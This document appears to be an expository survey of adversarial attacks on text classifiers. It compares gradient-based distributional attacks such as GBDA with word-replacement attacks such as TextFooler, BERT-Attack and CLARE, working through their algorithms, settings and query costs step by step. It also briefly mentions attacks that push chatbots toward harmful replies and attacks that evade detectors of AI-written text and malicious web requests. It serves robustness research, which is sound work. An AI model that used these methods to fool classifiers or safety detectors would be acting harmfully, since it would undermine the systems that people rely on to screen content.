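# Distributional attacks and heuristic word-replacement attacks on text models: which finds stronger and more natural adversarial examples

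## What an adversarial text is and how attacks are scored

An adversarial text is a piece of writing with small alterations that make a language model give a wrong answer, although a human reader would still give the right one. The model under attack is called the victim. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example, in which the victim judges whether one sentence implies another. In the first sentence, a man thinks "in circles of worry" and pulls himself back to his problem. In the second, he gets lost "in loops of worry" and snaps himself back. The victim answers with 83% confidence that the first implies the second. When the last "worry" is changed to "hell", it answers with 95% confidence that the first neither implies nor contradicts the second, though most readers would probably still say that the first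 implies the second.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004 and to two groups who independently used gradients to find them in 2013. It classes them as evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model rather than the model itself. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) say Jia and Liang were the first to attack deep networks that handle text. Two families of attack have since developed. Word-replacement attacks swap words for substitutes from a candidate list and test which swaps work. Distributional attacks use gradients to optimise a probability distribution over altered versions of a text, then draw samples from it.

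### From words to numbers

Most models attacked in this literature are text classifiers, which take a text and return one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative". The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words (in one example from Guo and colleagues, "juicy" becomes "juic" and "y"). It has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and represents each one with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The network's layers then turn the sequence of embeddings into one number per label, called a logit. The model returns the label with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

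A gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. An attacker on an image classifier can use it directly by changing every pixel a little in the harmful direction, since the result is still an image. This fails with text because words are discrete. The model does have a gradient with respect to its word embeddings, which are continuous, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a step along it can end at a point that matches no word. Rounding to the nearest word doesn't fix this, because a short step usually leads back to the original word, and over a long step the gradient measured at the start may no longer be accurate.

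The size of a change is also harder to judge in text than in images, because adding one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing one pixel does not change which animal a picture shows.

### The attack as a search

Both families try to solve the same problem, which Guo and colleagues write in a form borrowed from work on images. Let x be the original text, y its correct label, h the victim and x′ an altered text. The attacker looks for the x′ that solves

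minimise ℓ(x′, y; h) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is an adversarial loss, which falls as the victim model comes closer to a wrong answer. The function ρ measures how perceptible the change is, and ε is the largest ρ the attacker allows. This limit is a hard constraint, so the attacker rejects any x′ that exceeds it. With a soft constraint, the attacker instead minimises ℓ(x′, y; h) + λ·ρ(x, x′). A more perceptible change is then acceptable if it lowers the loss enough, and the weight λ determines how much lower the loss must be.

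Nobody has an exact ρ for text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed four kinds of constraint to stand in for it: the altered text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original and not look suspicious to a human reader. In practice, attacks use constraints that a computer can check. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) uses conditions that don't involve a person reading the text: the victim must misclassify x′, the share of changed words must stay under one threshold, a similarity score must stay above another, and the attacker has a fixed budget of queries to the victim.

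For ℓ, Guo and colleagues use the margin loss:

ℓ = max(logit of the correct class − largest logit among the other classes + κ, 0).

The constant κ is a safety margin. With κ = 0 the loss reaches zero once the correct class has lost its lead; with a larger κ, the wrong class must be ahead by at least κ. Take a film review whose correct label is "positive", with invented figures:

| Version of the review | Logit, positive | Logit, negative | Probability of "positive" | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 3 |
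|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | −1.0 | 95% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| One word changed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 62% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Two words changed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Four words changed | −1.2 | 2.0 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

With κ = 0, the search can stop after changing two words. With κ = 3, it continues until the model assigns about 95% probability to the wrong answer. This requires changing two more words, but the resulting example is more likely to also fool a slightly different model.

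Many word-replacement attacks use the cross-entropy loss instead. It depends only on the probability of the correct label, so the attack keeps trying to lower that probability even after the model's answer has flipped. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) prefer the margin loss for this reason in *TEXTGRAD*, a later gradient attack. Once the margin loss reaches zero, it no longer contributes to the total loss, and the remaining optimisation steps can make the text more fluent.

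### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. (NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data.) A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the output. In the soft-label setting, the victim returns class probabilities, so the attacker can see that the first change in the table lowered the model's confidence from 95% to 62% and was worth keeping. In the hard-label setting, the victim returns only its final answer, so the same change appears to have had no effect.

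*SEP-Attack* (2026) classifies TextFooler, a widely used word-replacement attack, as a soft-label method. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) of Guo and colleagues as a white-box method. Comparing the two families therefore often means comparing attackers with different information. Transfer attacks make this distinction less clear, because the attacker prepares altered texts on a model with known parameters and then tries them on another model, which may need to return only a label.

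### Measures of strength

After-attack accuracy is the share of inputs that the victim model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer to a wrong one. It is easy to convert between the two if the denominator is clear. Guo and colleagues report that BERT-Attack, a word-replacement method, cut accuracy on a news dataset from 95.1% to 10.6%. The victim was BERT, a 2018 Google language model used throughout these experiments. Out of every 1,000 articles, BERT classified 951 correctly before the attack, and the attack flipped 845 of those, a success rate of 88.9%. Chen and colleagues also count only originally correct inputs. Dividing by all 1,000 articles would give 84.5%.

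A success rate can also make an attack look stronger than it is when the victim model was already performing poorly. Liang and colleagues report a 93.5% success rate for their method on a question-sorting task, but the victim was a small version of the language model Qwen2.5 that had no training for the task and was only 23.7% accurate before any attack.

Any figure for an attack's strength should come with the number of queries, which is how many texts the attacker submits to the victim for each input. Liang and colleagues compared eight attacks that had 100 queries per text and access only to the victim's labels, and none flipped more than 9.7% of BERT's answers on Yelp reviews. Guo and colleagues had earlier reported that BERT-Attack, which uses the victim's probabilities, cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.3% to 5.1% with 273 queries per text. The two experiments also differed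 in how much of the text an attack could change, so queries and access do not fully explain the gap, but the gap shows how much the test conditions can change the score.

### Measures of meaning and naturalness

Two automatic scores recur. For cosine similarity, a separate model turns the original and the altered text into one vector each, p and q, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

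cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Researchers treat a high value as a sign that the attack preserved the text's meaning. The value depends on the model that produces the vectors, and Guo and colleagues use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.

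Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values count as more fluent. A perplexity of 50 means that each next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. Hou and colleagues compute it with a large version of GPT-2, and figures from different scoring models are not comparable. Fluency does not imply faithfulness, since a fluent sentence can say the opposite of the original.

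Neither score can substitute for human judgment. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue that an attack on a system whose output people will see must meet two human criteria. An altered text is valid if readers give it the same label as the original, and natural if they take it for unaltered human writing. The study showed 378 people texts from nine word-replacement attacks, mixed with originals. To measure validity, it compared each reader's label with the dataset's. To measure naturalness, it asked readers whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it, then asked about grammar, clarity of meaning and which words looked changed. Readers matched the dataset's label on only 88.78% of the unaltered originals, so that figure is a fairer baseline for validity than 100%.

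Guo and colleagues tested perceptibility differently. They showed people an altered and an unaltered snippet together and gave them ten seconds to pick the altered one, so someone guessing would be right half the time. Because this is a different task from judging a text alone, the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

### The tasks that recur

- **AG News**: sort news items into four topics; about 43 words each.
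- **Yelp**: decide whether a customer review is positive or negative; about 133 words.
- **IMDB**: decide the same for film reviews.
- **SST-2**: decide the same for short extracts from film reviews; about 8 words.
- **MNLI**: decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may alter either sentence, and papers often report the two cases separately.

Text length determines how many words an attack can change under a percentage limit. A 10% limit allows about thirteen changes in an average Yelp review and none in an eight-word sentence, so Liang and colleagues left out SST-2 sentences of ten tokens or fewer.

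### What "distributional" means here

In this literature, "distributional" refers to a probability distribution over versions of a single input. The attacker starts with one text, such as a review, and assigns probabilities to the words that could appear at each position. Each draw from the distribution produces a complete altered review, and the attacker adjusts the probabilities until most draws fool the model under attack.

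Elsewhere in machine learning, "distributional" often refers to a whole dataset. A classifier trained on film reviews faces a distribution shift when it is applied to restaurant reviews, and it may fail even though nobody has altered a text.

Newer work on chatbots uses "distributional" in another sense. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) calls its objective distributional because a language model can give many different replies to one prompt. The attack searches for a single prompt that maximises the expected harmfulness of those replies, so the distribution is over the model's outputs rather than the attacker's text. Results for attacks that are distributional in one sense are not evidence about attacks that are distributional in another.

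### The claim

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, attack systems that answer questions about images. They alter the wording of a question by optimising a distribution over altered questions, much as Guo and colleagues did in 2021. Ramesh Babu and colleagues write that this approach can find "stronger and more natural adversarial examples" than heuristic word replacement. Guo and colleagues had made a similar case, with experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and other models that are small and old by present standards.

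The claim is that distributional attacks find adversarial examples that are both stronger and more natural. If they are stronger, a distributional attack should leave the victim model with lower after-attack accuracy than a word-replacement attack with the same access and budget. If they are more natural, readers should find them harder to tell from ordinary writing. Both comparisons require valid examples, because a text that people would label differently from the original is not adversarial. An attacker can also trade strength against naturalness. When Guo and colleagues lowered the weight on similarity, their attack made more aggressive changes and fooled other models with fewer queries. The claim therefore holds only if the distributional attack is both stronger and more natural at the same setting.

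## The case for replacing words from a list of substitutes

A word-replacement attack needs only the target model's outputs and makes only ordinary word swaps. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text classifiers, still listed TextFooler and a close relative, BAE, as the standard baselines for black-box word substitution.

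### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler begins by finding the words that matter most to the victim. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and notes how far the probability of the correct label y has fallen:

I(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without wᵢ).

If deleting a word changes the victim model's answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new answer's probability to the word's score. For example, if deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 40% and raises that of "negative" from 5% to 60%, the word scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. TextFooler discards function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar, and sorts the rest by score.

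It then takes the highest-scoring word and builds a candidate list for it:

1. Collect the 50 nearest words by word vector, keeping only those whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. The vectors come from a set built for finding synonyms.
2. Remove any candidate that is a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Remove the candidate if the similarity is not above a preset threshold, which the paper leaves as a symbol, ε.
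4. Submit the surviving texts to the victim.

If any of these texts changes the predicted label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most lowers the probability of the correct label, if any swap lowers it, and goes on to the next word.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, while changing the same share of the text, BERT's after-attack accuracy on AG News was 80.8% rather than 12.5%. The sentence check weakens the attack only slightly and improves the substitutes. Removing it lowered after-attack accuracy on IMDB from 13.6% to 11.2%. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaces the last word with "affective" if the check is on and with "diction" if it is off.

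In the paper's prose, the check compares each new text with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each new text with the version altered so far. If the pseudocode is right, several small shifts in meaning could add up without any single swap failing the check.

Some bad swaps still get through. One of the paper's examples turns "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to one sense of "show", but a single word vector covers all of a word's senses. In another example, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running". This swap is harmless in a film review, but it matters when the task is to decide whether the sentence follows from one about a kid in a red hat.

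### Substitutes from a masked language model

TextFooler's list of neighbours for a word is the same in every sentence. In 2020 three attacks replaced it with the predictions of a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words around them. BERT is such a model, so an attacker could use one copy of BERT to choose substitutes for an attack on another copy.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the chosen word and takes BERT's 50 most probable replacements. These usually fit the grammar but may change the meaning. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". BAE therefore also requires the replacement to have the same part of speech and the new sentence to have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. It can insert words as well as replace them, so "This film offers many delights" can become "This lovely film platform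 offers many pleasant delights".

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest substitutes without masking the original word. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in, BERT tends to suggest words related to it. Leaving the words unmasked also lets a single pass through BERT produce candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary. When BERT splits a rare word into fragments, the attack combines the predictions for each fragment and ranks the combinations by perplexity. Ten predictions for each of three fragments would give 1,000 combinations. On IMDB, BERT-Attack needed an average of 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and took 16 seconds instead of 42.

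CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can replace a word, insert one or merge two into one, at any position. Its candidate list for a position is

Z = { z : p(z | context) > k and sim(x, x with z) > ℓ }.

Here p is the masked language model's probability for the word z, and sim is the sentence similarity. CLARE picks the word from this list that most lowers the victim's probability for the correct label. A text of n words has up to 3n possible edits, one of each kind per position. CLARE keeps the best edit at each position, sorts these edits and applies them in order until the victim's predicted label changes.

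The paper shows how TextFooler and CLARE each alter a news item about a network that will "deliver live television to Sprint mobile phone customers". TextFooler changes five words in the item, turning "deliver live television" into "doing viva television". CLARE changes "live" to "cable" and replaces "the chipmaker" with the company's name. Both attacks change the model's prediction from science and technology to business.

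Li, Zhang and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to filter out TextFooler's synonyms that read badly. Perplexity on AG News fell from 331 to 145, but the success rate also fell, from 56.1% to 23.1%. Probably few of the word-vector neighbours that TextFooler uses as synonyms suit any particular sentence, so a strict filter leaves the attack with few words to try. CLARE, which uses a masked language model to propose words that suit the sentence, reached a perplexity of 86 with a success rate of 79.1%.

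### The size of the search

Once the lists of substitutes exist, the attacker has to choose a combination of words from them. Zang, Qi and colleagues frame the attack this way in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), separating the step that limits the possible texts from the step that searches them.

Take a text in which ten words can change and each has 20 substitutes. Every position has 21 options, counting the original word, so the number of possible texts is

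21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201, or about 1.7 × 10¹³.

If each word in a ten-word text has 20 substitutes, there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible texts. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 500 years. A greedy pass needs ten queries to rank the words and at most 10 × 20 = 200 to test the substitutes, so it needs no more than 210 in total. In general, n words with m substitutes each give (m + 1)ⁿ possible texts, while the greedy pass needs at most n + nm queries. Doubling the length of the text therefore squares the number of possible texts but only doubles the maximum number of queries in the greedy pass.

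The attack usually needs far fewer queries than that limit. For a 215-word IMDB review with 50 candidates per word, the formula gives 10,965 queries. TextFooler averages 1,134, about a tenth of this, because it skips function words, filters out many candidates and stops as soon as the label flips.

### What a greedy pass can miss

The saving comes from judging swaps one at a time, and sometimes two swaps work only together. Suppose a review praises a "sharp and witty script", and the victim gives these invented probabilities for "positive":

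| | "witty" stays | "witty" becomes "droll" |
|---|---|---|
| **"sharp" stays** | 90% | 91% |
| **"sharp" becomes "keen"** | 92% | 35% |

Changing both words fools the victim, but each change on its own makes the victim slightly more confident in its original prediction, so TextFooler rejects both and never tries them together. If the first swap had lowered the probability of that prediction by even one point, TextFooler would have kept it and then found the second.

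Testing every pair would solve this case, but it would require testing 18,000 texts, since ten words form 45 pairs and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of substitutes. Testing every triple would require 960,000. CLARE is more prone to the problem than TextFooler because it scores all its edits on the original text and does not rescore them as the text changes.

Some evidence suggests that combinations matter on real texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE fooled BERT by mixing replacements and insertions, but not with either kind of edit alone, on 5.7% of short film reviews and 7.5% of sentences in a task on subjective and objective writing. BAE searches greedily, so these figures leave out any combination that a greedy search could not reach.

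A more recent failure is harder to interpret. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a greedy word-swap attack on a detector of AI-generated text, using substitutes suggested by BERT. On 49 of 50 texts, no single swap lowered the detector's score enough to be worth making. The paper concludes that the signal is spread across the whole text. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the detector could be fooled only by several swaps at once. The attack may also have failed because BERT favours predictable words, and replacing one predictable word with another does little to make a text look human.

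### Genetic and swarm search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts instead of one. In each round it favours the texts that come closest to fooling the victim model, combines words from pairs of them to make new texts, and adds random substitutions. It can therefore combine a text containing "keen" with one containing "droll" to produce a text containing both. Alzantot and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind in 2018.

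Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which engineers first developed for continuous problems by imitating flocks of birds. Each of 60 "particles" is a complete altered text, and it starts as the original with one random word changed. The algorithm records the best text each particle has reached and the best that any of them has reached, where "best" means the highest probability for the wrong label. In every round a particle may copy words from its own record and then from the swarm's. Copying from its own record is more likely at first (a probability of 0.8, falling to 0.2), while copying from the swarm's becomes more likely later, so the particles spread out and then converge. Random swaps continue throughout, with probability

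max(0, 1 − 2 × share of words changed).

A text with a quarter of its words changed therefore mutates half the time, and one with half its words changed never mutates. The search ends when a text fools the victim model or after 20 rounds, which amount to about 1,200 texts.

Zang and colleagues ran different searches on the same lists of substitutes to separate the effect of the search from that of the candidates. When they attacked BERT on IMDB with synonyms from WordNet, a large electronic thesaurus, greedy search succeeded on 73.0% of texts, genetic search on 92.9% and swarm search on 96.2%. The gap was smaller for sentences of about eight words, where there are fewer combinations to miss, with success rates of 52.7%, 56.0% and 62.6% respectively. Against an older recurrent network on the same short sentences, greedy search did better than genetic search.

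The comparison does not hold the number of queries fixed. WordNet supplied about 3.6 substitutes per word and the texts had at most 100 words, so a greedy pass would have needed fewer than 500 queries, well under half of what a full swarm run uses. Some of the swarm search's advantage may come from trying more candidate texts.

A better list also helped. Zang and colleagues drew candidates from HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of a word with a few of about 2,000 basic units of meaning. They allowed a swap when a sense of one word had the same labels as a sense of the other. This gave almost 14 substitutes per word on IMDB and raised greedy search from 73.0% to 80.5%. But the substitutes are not always synonyms. For "pie", they include "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham", which would keep the sentiment of a review but change what it is about.

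When attacks differ in both their substitute lists and their search methods, the ordering can reverse. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the 2018 genetic attack left BERT with 45.7% accuracy on IMDB, against 13.6% for TextFooler, although the genetic attack used 6,493 queries and 43 minutes per review. The greedy attacks have remained the usual baselines partly because they need much less computation.

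### Advantages of whole-word swaps

None of these attacks needs the victim's gradients, so the victim's architecture hardly matters. Jin and colleagues used the same procedure on convolutional networks, recurrent networks and BERT. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) packages such attacks in a software library that works on any model that accepts a string and returns an output the attack can score. The library builds each attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating changes and a search method. It includes 16 published attacks, many of which share components. A researcher can aim TextFooler at a translation system by writing only a new goal.

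An attacker who replaces whole words can also ignore how the victim model splits text into tokens. Tokens can cause errors even in word-level attacks. Morris and colleagues mention programs that replaced part of a word with a complete word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too". Their library prevents this by storing the original text.

The constraints are hard, so an attacker can decide in advance how much fluency or similarity to give up. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how these constraints affect CLARE on AG News. Removing the similarity threshold raised the success rate from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the language-model threshold raised it to 95.7%, but perplexity almost doubled and similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Keeping the constraints therefore lowers an attack's success rate, which would put it at a disadvantage in a comparison on success rate alone. Hard constraints also depend on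 how accurately the underlying score measures fluency or similarity, as "testify" shows.

The edits are also easy to inspect. In an example from *TextAttack*, "Perfect performance by the actor" becomes "Spotless performance by the actor", and a classifier's prediction changes from 99% positive to 100% negative. A reader can see which word caused the change and judge whether the meaning survived. Over many texts, the edits can show what a classifier depends on. In CLARE's attacks on AG News, 64% of the replaced words were nouns, which suggests that the attacked model classified news largely by characteristic nouns.

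Because these attacks produce ordinary labelled texts, developers can add them to the training data. When Li, Ma and colleagues did this with BERT on MNLI, after-attack accuracy rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by only half a percentage point.

Recent work on defences still uses these attacks as tests. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting altered texts, calls word-level attacks "the primary practical threat" to language systems, arguing that spell-checkers catch many character-level attacks and that sentence-level rewrites succeed less often and change the meaning more. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests against TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE. The detector's accuracy under these attacks was between 63% and 84%. The paper adds that an altered request may be very similar to the original but have invalid syntax or no longer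 work as an attack.

### Finding the important words with fewer queries

TextFooler makes one query per word before its first swap, so long texts require many queries. BinarySelect (2025) divides the text in two, deletes each half in turn and continues with the half that matters more, but it can overlook a word whose neighbours matter little. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. It divides the text into several parts until a part is shorter than a tenth of the original, then tests that part's words one by one. In a 200-word review divided into thirds, this finds an influential word in about 17 queries instead of 200. The attack has to repeat the process for every further word, so the overall saving is much smaller.

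The tests covered six victim models, including Meta's Llama 3. Against DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the best variant cut the average number of queries on IMDB from 425 to 362, about 15%, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. The paper's headline saving of 25.82% is measured against BinarySelect, which needed 484 queries. The gain was larger for GPT-2, where queries fell from 593 to 428 and the success rate rose from 90% to 98%. For Llama 3, the best variant saved only 15 queries out of 430. These averages cover only successful attacks. Compared with the older attacks CLARE and PWWS, the new methods used at most a quarter as many queries but changed two to four times as much of the text.

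Liang and colleagues drop the word-by-word ranking. Their PivotAttack looks for a set of "pivot" words such that the label rarely changes as long as those words stay, whatever happens to the rest. It finds the set with a multi-armed bandit, a method that gives more of a limited number of trials to the options that have done well so far, and then replaces words with synonyms only within that set. Because it tests words in groups, it may detect joint effects that deleting one word at a time would miss. It also works when the victim model returns only a label, as does *LBA* (2026), another synonym attack with a fixed query budget.

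### Victims whose outputs change

Most of these attacks assume a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot asked to choose between "joy" and "sadness" may answer "happy", and some classifiers return several labels at once. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) handle such outputs by training a stand-in model. They submit 50 texts to the victim, convert each text and its answer into vectors, and group the results into three clusters. The stand-in learns to predict a text's cluster. For each text, the attack then picks the cluster furthest away in meaning, ranks words by how much deleting them raises that cluster's probability, and swaps in synonyms. It stops when the stand-in's prediction changes or when similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

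Apart from the 50 texts at the start, the attack needs very few queries. With one query per text, it changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed, on an average of 45.5% of short emotional messages and 41.4% of film-review extracts. When the attack had five candidates per text and needed only one to work, both figures rose to about 69%. The film-review task has five grades, from "very negative" to "very positive", and any change of grade counts as a success, so some successes may be one-grade changes that human readers would also disagree about.

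Systems with several stages have proved harder to fool. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on fact-checkers that retrieve evidence before judging a claim. Word-level and character-level attacks, including TextFooler and CLARE, fooled the modern systems at most 3.9% of the time, while a language model that rewrote whole claims succeeded 20% to 40% of the time. The paper calls the comparison asymmetric because the fact-checkers returned only true or false. The older attacks need probabilities, so they had to prepare their texts on substitute models, whereas the rewriter received feedback from the real target.

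*RL-ATTACK* (2026) objects that TextFooler and BERT-Attack take their candidate words from outside resources not fitted to the victim. This objection applies even when the victim returns probabilities, because those outputs help the attack choose among the words on the list but cannot add new ones. For example, TextFooler will never try the most damaging word if its similarity to the original is 0.69.

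## The case for optimising a probability distribution over texts

GBDA gives every token in the victim model's vocabulary a probability at every position in the text, so it needs no list of substitutes. It then uses gradients to move probability towards tokens that make the victim model's prediction wrong. Guo and colleagues used gradients because gradient-based attacks on image classifiers can reduce accuracy to zero on almost any task, while word-replacement attacks on text were less effective.

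### A score for every token at every position

The attacker adjusts a matrix of numbers, Θ. It has one row for each of the n tokens in the text and one column for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The entry Θᵢⱼ is a score for putting vocabulary item j at position i, and softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities:

πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ).

To produce an altered text, the attacker draws one token independently from each row. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so Θ has about 1.3 million entries for a 43-token news item.

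Suppose the sentence is "He got lost in loops of worry" and the vocabulary contains only "worry", "hell" and "juice". If the last row of Θ is (2, 0, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so about four draws in five keep "worry".

The attacker wants the Θ whose draws fool the victim on average:

minimise over Θ the expected value of ℓ(z, y; h), where z is a text drawn from Θ.

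Here ℓ is the margin loss. Gradient descent cannot work on this directly because a tiny change to Θ usually leaves the drawn token unchanged and occasionally swaps it for another. The loss therefore either stays the same or jumps.

### Letting gradients through a random draw

GBDA gets round this in two steps. The first is to let the victim read mixtures of words. A transformer normally looks up one embedding per token, and GBDA replaces the lookup with a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

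e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j).

If one token has all the weight, this is that token's ordinary embedding. Otherwise it is a point somewhere between words.

The second step makes the random draw itself smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently found the same way to do this. They started from an older trick for drawing from a list of probabilities: add a random number g to each score and pick the item with the largest total. If g = −log(−log u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this picks each item with exactly its softmax probability. Noise of this kind has a Gumbel distribution. The two papers replaced "pick the largest" with a softmax at a temperature T:

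π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

All the randomness is now in g, which doesn't depend on Θ. Once g is fixed, the output changes smoothly with Θ, so it has a gradient.

In the three-word example, values of u of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.26 give noise of about (0.1, 1.5, −0.3). Adding it to (2, 0, 0) gives totals of (2.1, 1.5, −0.3), and the sample then depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | "worry" | "hell" | "juice" |
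|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

At 0.1 the sample is nearly one-hot, with almost all the weight on one token. A different draw of noise, say (−0.5, 2.0, 0.4), would have given "hell" the most weight.

Jang and colleagues note that a low temperature gives samples close to real tokens but gradients that vary widely from draw to draw, while a high temperature gives steadier gradients but samples that look less like tokens. They usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. GBDA keeps the temperature fixed at 1, because its released code, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, calls PyTorch's Gumbel-softmax function without specifying a temperature and so uses the default. During optimisation, the victim model therefore receives inputs like those in the middle row of the table.

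### Penalties for odd language and lost meaning

The full objective adds two soft constraints to the margin loss:

L(Θ) = expected value of [ ℓ(e(π̃), y; h) + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · ρ(x, π̃) ].

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the fluency penalty. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the penalty is high when the text contains tokens the model thought unlikely. For a mixture, the attack averages over the tokens in it. Suppose that after "lost in loops of" the language model gives "worry" a probability of 0.2, "hell" 0.7 and "juice" 0.1. The mixture (0.61, 0.33, 0.06) then has a penalty of

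−(0.61 log 0.2 + 0.33 log 0.7 + 0.06 log 0.1) = 1.24,

compared with 0.36 for "hell" alone. The gradient of this term pushes the row towards "hell", whatever the victim's answer.

The similarity penalty ρ is one minus BERTScore, a measure that compares two texts token by token. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore matches every original token with the most similar token in the altered text and takes a weighted average of the similarities:

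R(x, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ).

The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ belong to the original and the altered text. The weights wᵢ add up to one and are larger for rarer words, so losing "accession" lowers the score more than losing "the". Although the score is called BERTScore, GBDA takes the vectors from the same left-to-right model it uses to measure fluency. In such a model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so changing the last word of a sentence doesn't change the vectors of the earlier words.

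### Settings and the starting point

Guo and colleagues run 100 iterations of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a batch of 10 noisy samples per iteration. They set the fluency weight λ_lm to 1. They choose λ_sim between 20 and 200, and the margin κ from 3, 5 and 10, by testing on held-out data.

These weights set how much each penalty counts relative to the victim's logit margin. With λ_sim = 50, a 0.02 drop in BERTScore adds as much to the loss as a one-unit change in the margin. The paper writes the fluency penalty as a sum over tokens, but the code averages it, so multiplying the text's perplexity by 2.7 also adds one unit, regardless of the text's length.

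Every entry of Θ starts at zero except the entry for the original token in each row, which starts at a constant C of 12 or 15. The original token's starting probability is therefore

e^C / (e^C + 30,521).

| C | Probability of keeping each token | Expected changes in 43 tokens | Draws that leave all 43 unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.84 | 6.8 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 67% |

At this stage the changes are random, because every other token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With C = 12, about one token in six is random in the first texts the victim model receives. With C = 15, most sampled texts are still the original. Neither value keeps the attack close to the original for long, because Adam scales each entry's step by the recent size of that entry's gradient. A score can therefore move by roughly 0.3 per iteration, or 30 over the whole run, even if its token began with a tiny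 probability.

After the last iteration, the attacker draws real tokens from Θ, converts them to text, splits the text into tokens again and submits it to the victim. About 2% of tokens change in this conversion. The attack stops at the first draw that the victim gets wrong, or after 100 draws.

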